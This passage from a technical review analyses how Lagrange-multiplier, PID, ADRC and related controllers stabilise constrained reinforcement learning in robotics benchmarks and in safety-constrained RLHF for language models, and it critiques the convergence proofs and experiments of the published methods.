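$$I_k=\big[I_{k-1}+g_k\big]_+,\qquad \lambda_k=\Big[K_P\,g_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\big[J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi_{k-1})\big]_+\Big]_+ .$$

The proportional term responds to the current violation and vanishes when the violation ends. The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is rising, even if the policy is still within budget, and is zero when the cost is falling. The integral term is still needed because the other two vanish once the cost settles at the budget, where the multiplier must still equal λ*.

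In the toy problem, with a small policy step η and no derivative term, the violation x obeys the equation of a spring with friction:

$$\ddot x+\eta K_P\,\dot x+\eta K_I\,x=0 .$$

The plain update has no damping. If the program computes each multiplier from the newest cost, without projection, the pair converges from every starting point exactly when K_P > 0 and η(2K_P + K_I) < 4. PI control (PID without the derivative term) therefore has a last-iterate guarantee for this one game.

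The proportional-integral update changes the multiplier by K_I g_k + K_P(g_k − g_{k−1}) between two rounds, which is the optimistic step K_I(2g_k − g_{k−1}) when the two gains are equal. A larger K_P damps the oscillation more strongly. With η = 0.1, K_I = 0.1 and K_P = 1, the run that starts at p = 0.5 peaks at 0.86, dips to 0.21 and then stays below 0.32, whereas the plain run keeps swinging between 0 and 0.65. The first unsafe phase still lasts about 33 rounds, but its total excess falls from 17.6 to 11.5.

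The derivative term, by contrast, reduces the first overshoot for small steps in the toy problem, but it does not by itself make later loops shrink.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues built their controller on PPO and tested it in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, where robots move towards goals among randomly placed hazards. The plain multiplier oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the environments. On the button task, adding a proportional gain of K_P = 1 to the controller with integral gain K_I = 0.01 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried, from 50 to 200.

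They then varied K_I over several orders of magnitude on a harder task for the same robot, with a limit of 50. Under the plain update, a larger K_I made the cost swings faster and smaller until they disappeared, but it also reduced the reward. Proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 reduced most oscillations to the noise level once K_I was above 0.0001, and the reward stayed fairly high as long as K_I was below 0.1.

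The toy problem explains both effects of a large K_I. With small steps, the plain update conserves K_I x² + ηy², where y is the multiplier's error. An initial error in the multiplier therefore makes the cost swing in proportion to √(η/K_I), while an initial error in the policy makes the multiplier swing in proportion to √(K_I/η). Raising K_I alone reduces the cost swings but enlarges the multiplier swings. In the button task, K_I = 0.1 made the penalty weight swing between extremes, and the agent got less reward in the long run. PI control with K_I = 0.001 kept the weight fairly steady.

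Stooke and colleagues measured safety by the strong violation over all of training. PI control lowered it in all four tasks they examined, for every K_I below 0.1, and each point was an average over four runs. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on the button task. In a simpler task, where they raised the limit from 10 to 35 midway through, the derivative term also made the cost rise more gradually, which gives a human supervisor more time to intervene.

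### Active disturbance rejection

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, replace PID with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). Their controller treats everything that moves the cost, apart from the multiplier, as one unknown disturbance. An observer estimates this disturbance from recent costs, and the multiplier offsets it. The controller also follows a moving target r, which starts at the present cost and approaches the budget smoothly, so an unsafe policy does not meet the full penalty at once. With e = J_C − r for the distance from that target, the update is

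$$\lambda=(k_p+\omega k_d)\,e+(k_d+\omega)\,\dot e+\omega k_p\!\int\! e\,dt-\ddot r ,$$

where ω is the observer's gain. The program sets ω during training from how abruptly the measured cost has been changing.

If the target stays fixed at the budget, this is a PID controller with gains K_P = k_p + ωk_d, K_I = ωk_p and K_D = k_d + ω. The plain update is the case k_p = ω² and k_d = −ω. The controller's designers require k_d to be positive, which excludes the plain update even though the formula covers it. The requirement also excludes the PID baseline in their experiments, whose gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01 would need a k_d of about −0.08.

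The table shows the percentage of training in two tasks during which the cost exceeded the limit of 25. TRPO is a forerunner of PPO, while DDPG and TD3 learn from stored experience.

| Base algorithm | CarPush: plain / PID / ADRC | RacecarGoal: plain / PID / ADRC |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 / 62 / 42 | 81 / 72 / 47 |
| TRPO | 55 / 45 / 29 | 64 / 49 / 34 |
| DDPG | 66 / 52 / 47 | 71 / 72 / 68 |
| TD3 | 81 / 70 / 41 | 75 / 73 / 71 |

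ADRC had the lowest rate in every row, but its advantage over PID ranged from about 2 points to nearly 30. The 74% reduction in violations cited in the abstract is the best case. With PPO, the average training cost under ADRC still exceeded the limit, at 29 in one task and 30 in the other.

In an ablation with PPO on RacecarGoal, the full method was over the limit for 33% of training, compared with 65% without the moving target and 79% for PID. Much of the improvement thus came from the target, which one could also add to a PID controller. Stronger gains may explain some of the rest, since ADRC's integral gain exceeds the baseline's whenever ω is above 0.1 and the PID controller had one setting for all tasks.

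The method also has settings of its own, and its results are sensitive to one of them, k_p. On RacecarGoal, the violation rate fell from 70% to 20% as k_p fell from 1 to 0.01, though every value beat the baselines. The baseline results also varied between experiments. On the same task, plain TRPO was over the limit 64% of the time in the main comparison and 87% in the sensitivity test.

### Integral wind-up

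Engineers call it wind-up when an integral controller accumulates far more correction than it needs while the system is slow to respond. This happens in the plain toy run, where the multiplier stays high long after the policy has stopped taking any risk.

Tight budgets make this worse because a cost cannot fall below zero. With a budget of 0.3, the worst policy adds 0.7 to the running total in a round and the safest removes 0.3. With a budget of 0.02, these figures are 0.98 and 0.02, so undoing one round of the worst policy takes 49 rounds of the safest. The bracket around I_k in the PID rule stops a long safe period from building up credit for later violations, but it does not prevent this problem.

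Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, met wind-up when a tight constraint coincided with an unsafe initial policy. They replaced the running total with a weighted average that gradually forgets old violations:

$$I_{k+1}=(1-w)\,I_k+w\,g_k .$$

On a task where a simulated car drives to a series of goals, ordinary PID often violated the limit of 25 and earned erratic rewards. The weighted version met the limit and earned higher rewards.

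Forgetting past violations leaves the policy permanently over budget, as does regularising the multiplier in the convergence proofs. When such a controller settles, I equals the current violation g, so the multiplier is (K_P + K_I)g. To hold the multiplier at λ*, the policy must exceed the budget by λ*/(K_P + K_I). In the toy problem with gains of 1 and 0.1, the multiplier could never rise above 0.77, and the policy would settle smoothly at p = 1. Larger gains shrink the excess, and a stricter training budget can offset it.

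### A separate price for every state

A single multiplier penalizes cost at the same rate in every state. Some researchers constrain the future cost from each state separately, which requires a multiplier for each state. A neural network λ_w(s) with weights w, called a multiplier network, can output these multipliers.

The plain update adjusts the multiplier network's weights in proportion to the violation at each sampled state. Because states share weights, a correction at a hazard also raises the multiplier in the safe area next to it. When the policy learns to avoid a hazard, the hazard drops out of the recent data, and the network may stop producing the multiplier it had learned there. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the strong oscillations of earlier multiplier networks to these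 two effects, in addition to the usual lag.

In states where the agent can no longer avoid harm, the violation never disappears, so their multipliers keep rising. This amounts to wind-up in a single state. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, warn that such unbounded multipliers can cause numerical problems. They also report that Lagrangian methods, whether they use one multiplier or a network, almost never reach zero cost, even at convergence.

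The 2026 remedy, called ALaM, has two parts. A quadratic penalty on the violation reacts immediately, as in the augmented Lagrangian for CMDPs. The program then computes a target price for each sampled state,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\big[\lambda(s)+\rho F(s)\big]_+ ,$$

where F(s) is the violation from that state and ρ is the penalty strength, and fits the network to these targets by regression. A safe state next to a hazard now has its own low target, which pulls its price back down.

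The experiments compared methods built on SAC on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each. A single multiplier and an ordinary multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID control of a single multiplier reduced the swings but often sacrificed reward. ALaM was steadier and had the best overall balance of return and cost. Keeping its penalty but replacing the regression with the plain gradient update increased the oscillation, so the penalty alone does not explain the result. ALaM's learned multipliers also made physical sense. They increased around an obstacle as the agent's speed rose, which fits the longer time needed to brake, whereas the ordinary network produced high multipliers almost everywhere.

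ALaM comes with a proof that the multipliers converge and that every limit point of the policies is optimal. The proof assumes that the networks represent all functions exactly, that each policy optimisation succeeds fully, and that return is concave and cost convex in the policy. The last assumption fails for CMDPs in general. The proof also uses a tolerance of zero, while the experiments allow 0.1. Because costs are never negative, no policy can satisfy a zero tolerance with slack.

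### Step size, starting value and scale

The documentation of two software libraries shows how much a developer has to guess when choosing the multiplier's initial value and learning rate. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that setting either too high can lead to low reward, and setting either too low can lead to violations. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* gives an example with a limit of 25, an initial multiplier of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. The ADRC study used the same three values for its plain baseline in every task.

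These choices determine how much violation a run accumulates before it settles. Without projection, a plain run's violations add up to the change in its multiplier divided by the step size, which is (λ* − λ₀)/K_I if the run ends at λ*. The same formula holds for PID control, with λ₀ as the integral term's starting contribution, because the other two terms are zero once the run settles. In the toy problem, the violations must add up to 10 whatever the value of K_P. Damping can stop later cycles, but a multiplier that starts too low still needs violations to raise it to λ*. Doubling K_I halves the total violation. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes λ* ten times larger, and the total violation too if λ₀ = 0.

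Stooke and colleagues tested this dependence on scale by multiplying the rewards by 0.1 and by 10. The learning curves changed dramatically, as if the controller's gains had been divided by the same factor. The team then rescaled the cost gradient in each round to match the length of the reward gradient, which made the curves nearly identical over the hundredfold range. This correction also tends to bring λ* close to 1, which suggests starting λ at 1.

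Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest study of sensitivity to the multiplier in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. On each of four navigation tasks, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten seeds each. The best multiplier differed between tasks, and even a well-chosen one could miss the target cost. On one task, the value that should have given a cost of 25 gave 4.75. A plain learned multiplier matched the best fixed one on two tasks and beat it on the other two, apparently because training took a different path.

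Spoor and colleagues found that PID control did not consistently beat the plain update, and concluded that PID control shifts the stability problem instead of solving it. An expanded version of the paper adds four tasks that limit a robot's speed. In three of them, agents trained with one of the two multiplier updates finished over the limit of 25 on average, though it was not always the same update.

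However, their controller was very weak, with K_P and K_I both set to 0.0001 and K_D to zero. When an agent's cost is twice the limit, the proportional term adds only 0.0025 to the multiplier, and the integral term takes 400 of the run's roughly 1,750 rounds to raise it by 1. The smallest proportional gain in the main experiments of Stooke and colleagues was at least 250 times larger, even after allowing for their scaling of costs. The study is good evidence that PID needs tuning, but it barely tests strong damping.

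PID control did less well in *Saute RL* (2022), which used stronger gains (K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01) on a car task and found no significant difference between PID and a plain multiplier, despite considerable tuning. PID had a lower mean cost during training, 13.7 against 16.7, but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of 83 or more, against 64 or more for the plain multiplier. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that PID performed worse than ReLOAD on their oscillating tasks.

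A multiplier can also fail in ways other than instability. In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark covering several types of robot, Lagrangian methods ranked highest for safety overall, but with robot arms they struggled to learn the task at all.

### Smooth curves and final policies

Damping makes a good final policy more likely, because once a run stops oscillating, the quality of its final policy no longer depends on when training stops. But most of these experiments measure all of training or its last stretch. Spoor and colleagues average over the last 5% of a run, about 88 rounds, and the ALaM comparison averages over the last 10%. The 65-round loop of the plain toy run would fit inside an 88-round window, and its average cost would be within 0.08 of the budget even though the policy was still oscillating.

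Tests of final policies are rarer. On a swimming task, the ADRC study reports violation rates of 12% to 14% for policies trained with its method and 28% to 38% for those trained with PID. All four policies had a mean cost below 25, so all met the CMDP constraint. Their violation rates differ because of the spread of costs around the mean, which the multiplier does not control directly.

There is little theory for neural policies. Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of their new terms to future work. The stability proof for ADRC assumes a simplified model in which the cost responds to the multiplier like a weight on a spring, and the paper explicitly makes no claim of global convergence for actual policies. In that model, the cost ends up within a band around the budget. With the published gains, a multiplier cap of 100 and one unit of time per update, the guaranteed half-width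 of the band is at least 2,000/ω, where ω is the observer gain. The gain would have to exceed 80 for this half-width to be smaller than the budget.

Spoor and colleagues raise the option of deploying the best policy seen during training instead of the last. This works well in the toy problem because an oscillating run passes close to p = 0.3 twice in every loop. In larger tasks, the choice has to weigh reward as well as cost, and it needs fresh test episodes because the lowest of many noisy cost estimates is likely to be too low. If 88 stored policies all had the same true cost and each estimate had a standard error of 5, the lowest estimate would typically be about 12 below the true cost.

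## Harmlessness training of language models as a constrained problem

Constrained RLHF treats the language model as the policy in a CMDP and uses a harm score as the cost. No formula measures the harm in a paragraph of text, so developers must first train a model to score it. In robotics, by contrast, a simulator can compute a robot's speed exactly.

### From preferences to a constrained problem

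Ordinary RLHF starts from a reference model π_ref, a language model that already follows instructions. Annotators compare two responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x and pick the more helpful one. The developer fits a reward model r(x,y) to these choices, assuming that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. Reinforcement learning then raises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

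Constrained RLHF adds a cost model c(x,y) for harm and a threshold d:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot|x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le d .$$

The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends after one step. The two-action toy problem therefore fits this setting if one action is a useful but risky response and the other is a safe refusal.

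### Safe RLHF step by step

Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *Safe RLHF* (2023). One pass through their pipeline has four steps.

1. Annotators label each response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. The developers train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
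3. PPO trains the language model on the reward minus λ times the cost, with a KL penalty.
4. During this training, λ rises while the average cost is above the threshold and falls while it is below.

The team ran the pipeline three times. Before the second and third runs, researchers attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses.

The safety labels give the cost scale a meaningful zero. Rankings alone cannot, because adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change how they compare. In the cost model's training loss, σ(c) is the probability that a response is unsafe, so a cost of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe.

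Dai and colleagues first require every response to have a cost of at most zero, then relax this to a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce the stricter version. They set the threshold to 0 in the first pass and −3 in the other two. Even the lower threshold permits some harmful responses. If nine responses in ten have a cost of −5 and the tenth has a cost of +10, the average is −3.5 and the constraint holds.

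#### The multiplier update

Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of the multiplier. With g_k for the amount by which the average cost exceeds the threshold,

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,g_k .$$

The multiplier can never become negative, so the update needs no projection. But small steps change λ by about αλ²g, so a small multiplier changes slowly. With α = 0.04, the value in the last two passes, and a steady excess of one unit (g = 1), λ takes about 225 rounds to climb from 0.1 to 1 and about 13 to climb from 1 to 2. A long safe period can therefore shrink λ enough that the method responds slowly to new violations.

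The policy update also departs from the standard Lagrangian. Safe RLHF adds half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, then divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. The policy therefore maximises

$$\frac{r-\lambda c}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL},$$

which amounts to a KL coefficient of β(1+λ)/2 on the usual objective. Only at λ = 1 does this equal β. If training settles, it settles on the solution of a constrained problem whose KL coefficient depends on the final multiplier.

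Du, Kong and Srikant point out in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) that Safe RLHF has no theorem for the model it outputs, and Li and colleagues list it among the methods without a last-iterate guarantee. Its update order is ambiguous. Dai and colleagues describe the policy and multiplier updates as alternating, but their formulas compute both from the same policy θ_k, as in simultaneous updating. They also estimate the average cost with a moving average, which further delays the multiplier's response.

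### How the KL penalty changes the problem

In the earlier convergence proofs, regularisation was an added device that could move the solution. In RLHF, the KL penalty is part of the objective from the start, so its damping causes no displacement from the stated problem. For each multiplier, exactly one policy maximises the Lagrangian:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big((r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)},$$

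where Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training with the multiplier fixed at λ* now has the right policy as its only optimum, which is not true of a plain CMDP.

A weak KL penalty leaves the policy very sensitive to the multiplier, as a small entropy bonus does in dual descent. Li and colleagues add a KL penalty to the toy problem with a budget of 0.3, using β = 0.05 and a reference policy of p = 0.3. The optimum is again p = 0.3 and λ = 1. The log-odds of the risky response differ from their reference value by (1 − λ)/β, so λ = 0.95 gives p = 0.54 and λ = 1.05 gives p = 0.14.

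The closed form describes a distribution over all possible responses, which a language model's network can only approximate.

### When the damping is strong enough

Li and colleagues use the toy problem to compare standard primal-dual updates with an optimistic version, using a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier. The standard run keeps oscillating, while the optimistic run converges. The stability calculation below, which is not from their paper, shows when the standard updates fail.

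Let u be the difference between the policy's log-odds and those of the reference, and let v = λ − 1. A natural gradient step of size α on the policy gives

$$u_{k+1}=(1-\alpha\beta)\,u_k-\alpha v_k .$$

The KL penalty supplies the factor 1 − αβ, which is 0.97 here. Near the solution, the violation p − 0.3 is about 0.21u, because 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 is the slope of the probability in the log-odds. With a multiplier step of s, simultaneous updating therefore has the matrix

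$$\begin{pmatrix}1-\alpha\beta&-\alpha\\ 0.21\,s&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are complex, and their squared modulus is the determinant, 1 − αβ + 0.21αs. This is below 1 only if s < β/0.21 ≈ 0.24. The condition does not depend on the policy's step size, and ordinary gradient steps give the same threshold. At s = 0.6, the squared modulus is 1.046 and the pair spirals outwards.

If the multiplier update uses the new policy, the squared modulus is 1 − αβ = 0.97 and the pair spirals inwards. If the policy is instead trained all the way to π_λ before each multiplier update, the multiplier's error is scaled by 1 − 0.21s/β each round, so s must be below 2β/0.21 for the error to shrink.

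| Procedure | Largest stable multiplier step | Behaviour near the solution at s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both updates at once | 0.24 | distance grows 2.3% per round |
| Policy first, then multiplier | about 31 | distance shrinks 1.5% per round |
| Exact best policy, then multiplier | 0.48 | error grows 1.5-fold per round and changes sign |

Solving the policy problem more accurately can thus turn a stable run into an unstable one, because the policy overreacts to each multiplier.

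Simultaneous and policy-first updates also behave very differently away from the solution. Suppose training starts at the reference policy with λ = 0. With simultaneous updates, training enters a loop of about 30 rounds in which p swings between about 0.01 and 0.82, and the policy is over budget in roughly 11 of those rounds. When the policy is updated first, p overshoots to 0.75, then to 0.62 a cycle later, and the swings continue to shrink.

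The conclusion to draw from the toy experiment therefore depends on the update order. Li and colleagues call its baseline "standard" updates and give the step sizes but not the order. Their general framework updates the policy first, but their bilinear example updates both at once. By this calculation, the oscillation they show matches simultaneous updates. A policy-first baseline would have converged near the solution at the same step sizes, without optimism.

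#### Larger problems and delayed costs

The threshold for simultaneous updates carries over to language models if the policy can represent any distribution. The 0.21 in the threshold is the variance of the cost at the solution. In general, this term is the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If that variance is 9 and β = 0.1, the multiplier step must be below about 0.011. Safe RLHF uses a step of αλ², which is between 0.01 and 0.04 at λ = 1, so whether the KL penalty damps its multiplier's swings depends on how widely the costs vary.

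Using a moving average of the cost makes the stability condition stricter. In the toy problem, if the newest round has a weight of 10% in that average, the largest stable multiplier step falls from about 31 to about 0.035, even when the policy is updated first. Averaging reduces noise, but the delay it adds can bring back oscillation that the KL penalty would otherwise have damped.

### The optimistic theorem and a gap in its proof

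The optimistic method of Li and colleagues keeps a base version and a prediction of both the policy and the multipliers, much as OPG-PD does, and includes the KL penalty in each policy step. Their theorem covers the base policy π̂_t and base multipliers λ̂_t in every round:

$$\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi_t)+\|\lambda^*-\hat\lambda_t\|^2\le K\rho^{\,t-1},\qquad \rho<1 .$$

It assumes the Slater condition, bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every response a probability of at least p_min > 0. It also assumes that each policy step finds the exact optimum over all distributions.

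The proof of this geometric rate contains an error. It relies on a lemma which states that, for all positive δ and θ,

$$\|a+b+c\|^2\ge(1-\delta)\|a\|^2+\Big(1-\tfrac1\delta\Big)\Big[(1-\theta)\|b\|^2+\Big(1-\tfrac1\theta\Big)\|c\|^2\Big].$$

With δ = ¼, θ = 1, a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.75. The lemma fails because its proof multiplies an inequality by 1 − 1/δ without reversing the inequality sign. This factor is negative for δ below 1, and the proof needs δ below 1 to make the multipliers' error shrink.

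The stated rate is also too fast for some problems. The formula for ρ does not depend on how strongly the policy affects the cost. Scaling the toy problem's cost and budget down to a tenth raises λ* to 10. With the theorem's suggested step sizes, the multiplier can rise by at most 0.012 per round. Starting from zero, it cannot pass 8.2 in 700 rounds, but the theorem implies that it should be within 0.04 of 10 by then.

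A weaker result still follows from the inequalities that precede the faulty lemma. They bound the sum of β KL(π*‖π̂_t) over all rounds by a constant, so the KL divergence goes to zero and the last policy converges to the optimum. The argument gives no rate for the last policy, but the best of the first T policies has a divergence of order at most 1/(βT).

For language models with adjustable weights, Li and colleagues state that training converges to a neighbourhood of the solution. Their proof uses the same lemma and treats the set of policies that the network can represent as convex, although they assume only that the set of parameters is convex. The size of the neighbourhood includes a term proportional to ε/p_min², where ε is the error in the parameters after each update. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, so p_min is at most about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰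 and no achievable training error would make the bound informative.

### Finding the multiplier before training

The closed form makes it possible to find the multiplier without training any policies. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024), Huang, Li and colleagues substitute it into the Lagrangian and obtain the dual function

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-d)}{\beta}\Big).$$

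Both averages use only responses from the reference model. The developer samples these once, scores them with the reward and cost models, and minimises D over one multiplier per constraint. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The language model then needs only one round of training, against the fixed reward r − λ*c.

They prove that D is convex and smooth. If no combination of the constraint scores depends on the prompt alone, the saddle point is unique and D is strongly convex near λ*, so projected gradient descent converges at a geometric rate once it is close to λ*. The curvature is the average variance of the cost divided by β, the same ratio that sets the stability thresholds above.

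Estimating D is harder when β is small, because rare responses can dominate the inner average. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a combined reward one unit higher than the others. At β = 0.1, it has about 22,000 times the weight of each other response, so it accounts for most of the average. A sample of 128 responses misses it 88% of the time.

A further theorem allows for errors in the learned models. The policy's shortfall in the objective is on the order of the reward model's error, and its violation of each constraint is on the order of the corresponding safety model's error. The theorem assumes that the true optimal policy satisfies the constraints under the estimated models, an assumption Du and colleagues call hard to verify. When a constraint binds, the true optimal policy lies exactly on the limit, so the assumption fails if the safety model even slightly overestimates how unsafe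 that policy is.

The guarantee applies to the ideal policy for the computed multiplier. The second stage approximates this policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. The trained network matches the ideal policy only if it can represent every policy and has enough data. The policy and multiplier don't oscillate because the multiplier no longer changes, but nothing corrects the trained model if its cost exceeds the threshold.

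### Solving the policy problem repeatedly

*Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (2025), by Zhang and others, returns to an iterative method that trains the language model to near-optimality for the current multiplier, measures the model's cost, updates the multiplier and repeats. Because the cost is measured on the trained model itself, the method can correct for a model that falls short of the ideal policy.

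Du and colleagues say its theory focuses on the duality gap that arises because a network cannot represent every policy. Li and colleagues object that training solves the inner problem only approximately, because it is non-convex in the weights, and that the repeated training takes a lot of computation. The multiplier step also needs care, as the limit of 0.48 in the toy problem shows.

### Primal-dual DPO

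Du and colleagues avoid training separate reward and cost models. They first train a model on the helpfulness comparisons with DPO. By the closed form, the logarithm of the ratio between this model's probabilities and the reference model's, multiplied by β, equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt. They can therefore use the model itself as a source of rewards. In each of K rounds, their algorithm then does three things:

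- trains a new policy on the harmlessness comparisons, with a loss that combines those rewards with the current multiplier
- estimates the policy's cost by asking annotators whether sampled responses are safe
- updates the multiplier and keeps it between zero and a cap.

The algorithm returns one of the K policies at random. The theorem bounds that policy's reward shortfall and constraint violation by a term of order 1/√K plus errors from limited data. This is an average-iterate guarantee, so it does not bound the shortfall or violation of the last policy.

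The data terms are also a serious problem for language models. The analysis treats each pair of prompt and response as a separate table entry, so data about one response give no information about another. Nearly every long response is absent from the preference data, and for such a response the bound on the violation is at least the largest possible cost, ignoring constants. A second version collects comparisons during training and adds exploration bonuses, which removes the dependence on the original data, but it still treats each pair as a separate entry.

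The theorem does not cover the two practical versions of the algorithm, because both skip the random draw. One uses a fixed multiplier of 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the model trained with a multiplier of 2 and adapts the multiplier using an existing cost model.

### Fixed penalties and fixed multipliers

A developer can also use preset values for the multiplier instead of adjusting it, as *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), by Wachi and others, does. Du and colleagues note that the method's error bound contains the gap between the chosen multiplier and the optimal one, and that the method cannot close this gap.

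*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. The usual argument for such penalties applies to the excess of the average cost over the threshold:

$$J_R(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})-\mu\,\big[J_C(\pi)-d\big]_+ .$$

If μ is larger than λ*, the maximiser of this objective solves the constrained problem exactly. In the toy problem, any μ above 1 gives p = 0.3, so the developer needs only an upper bound on λ*.

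This guarantee covers the maximiser, which training may not reach. The penalty switches on abruptly at the threshold, like the switching multiplier in CPD-PO. With μ = 2 and a policy step of 0.6, the toy policy eventually jumps between about 0.24 and 0.37. Smaller steps shrink these jumps.

A penalty on each response's own excess is a fixed reward, so standard RLHF can optimise it, but the resulting average cost no longer tracks the budget. In the toy problem, the risky response exceeds 0.3 by 0.7. A penalty of μ = 1 leaves p at 0.994, and μ = 2 reduces it to almost zero.

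### Applying the multiplier at inference time

LARA (2026) applies the multiplier when the model generates text. Given the closed form, a simple way to do this is to sample several responses from the reference model and pick one with probability proportional to exp((r − λc)/β). As the number of samples grows, the distribution of the chosen response approaches π_λ. The developer can change λ without retraining.

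With this approach, a guarantee can apply only to the whole system, including the reward and cost models that score the candidates. Anyone who runs the model's weights without the scoring step gets the reference model, with no guarantee. As in the one-shot method, the number of samples matters because the system cannot choose a response that it never sampled.

| Approach | What theory establishes | Policy covered |
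|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | no guarantee | none |
| Optimistic primal-dual | convergence, but the stated rate lacks a valid proof | last policy, if it can be any distribution |
| One-shot dualisation | error of the same order as the reward and safety models' errors | ideal policy for the computed multiplier |
| Repeated inner solving | bounds on the gap caused by a limited network | near-optimal solution of the inner problem |
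| Primal-dual DPO | error of order 1/√K plus data terms | random draw from K policies |
| Fixed penalty on the average | exact if the penalty exceeds λ* | maximiser of the penalised objective |
| Weighted sampling at inference | approaches π_λ as samples increase | whole system, including the scoring models |

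## What language-model experiments show about the final checkpoint

The experiments on constrained RLHF described below use research models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, so they cannot show whether any company trains its deployed models with a learned multiplier. Dai and colleagues mention Meta's widely released Llama 2, which has separate scores for helpfulness and safety, but they say its approach requires developers to adjust the weights by hand.

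### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues started in 2023 from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and named the models from their three rounds Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The Elo ratings from human comparisons imply that people would prefer Beaver-v3 to Alpaca-7B about 80% of the time for harmlessness and 89% of the time for helpfulness.

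These figures describe single models, not mixtures, so they are evidence about a policy that a developer could deploy. But the multiplier was only one of several possible causes of the results. Each round also used new preference labels and retrained reward and cost models, and the later rounds added attack prompts and used a lower threshold. The reference model also changed, because each round's KL penalty was measured from the model from the previous round.

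Dai and colleagues published a curve of how the multiplier changed during the first round only, next to a moving average of the cost. They explain that the multiplier shrinks once the model meets the constraint, which keeps training from overemphasising harmlessness. But the multiplier also falls after each violation in an oscillating run, and a moving average smooths out short swings. The curve therefore shows that the multiplier moved in the right direction, but it is weak evidence that training had settled.

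The final policy also depends on how the model picks its words. During training, the model sampled words at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more likely. For the plots of reward and cost, Dai and colleagues used greedy search, which always picks the most likely next word. The constraint applies only to the sampled policy. In the toy problem, greedy search turns p = 0.4 into p = 0 and p = 0.6 into p = 1, so it can make a policy safer or more dangerous. Developers therefore have to test the model with the settings users will get.

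### A learned multiplier against fixed weights

To test whether adjusting the multiplier helps, Dai and colleagues trained seven models with fixed cost weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. The very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but still smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

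In theory, a learned multiplier should have no such advantage over the best fixed weight, because the KL penalty makes the constrained solution the only optimum at λ*. The best fixed weight may have fallen between the values tested. Safe RLHF's formula also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty as the multiplier changes, so a fixed weight of 1 and a learned multiplier that ends at 1 may not have solved the same problem throughout training. The experiment supports the learned multiplier as a convenient way to find a good balance, but it does not show that a model needs a changing multiplier.

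*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, keeps the same multiplier update and moving average of the cost, whereas *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty.

### An optimistic multiplier on a 7B model

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of a last-iterate method on a language model. They started from the same Alpaca-7B model, used about 27,000 training prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K dataset, and took their reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. The final model from their optimistic method met the constraint and earned a competitive reward, while the final model from the standard method was less safe. On about 3,000 test prompts, the optimistic model also scored higher on average for both helpfulness and safety.

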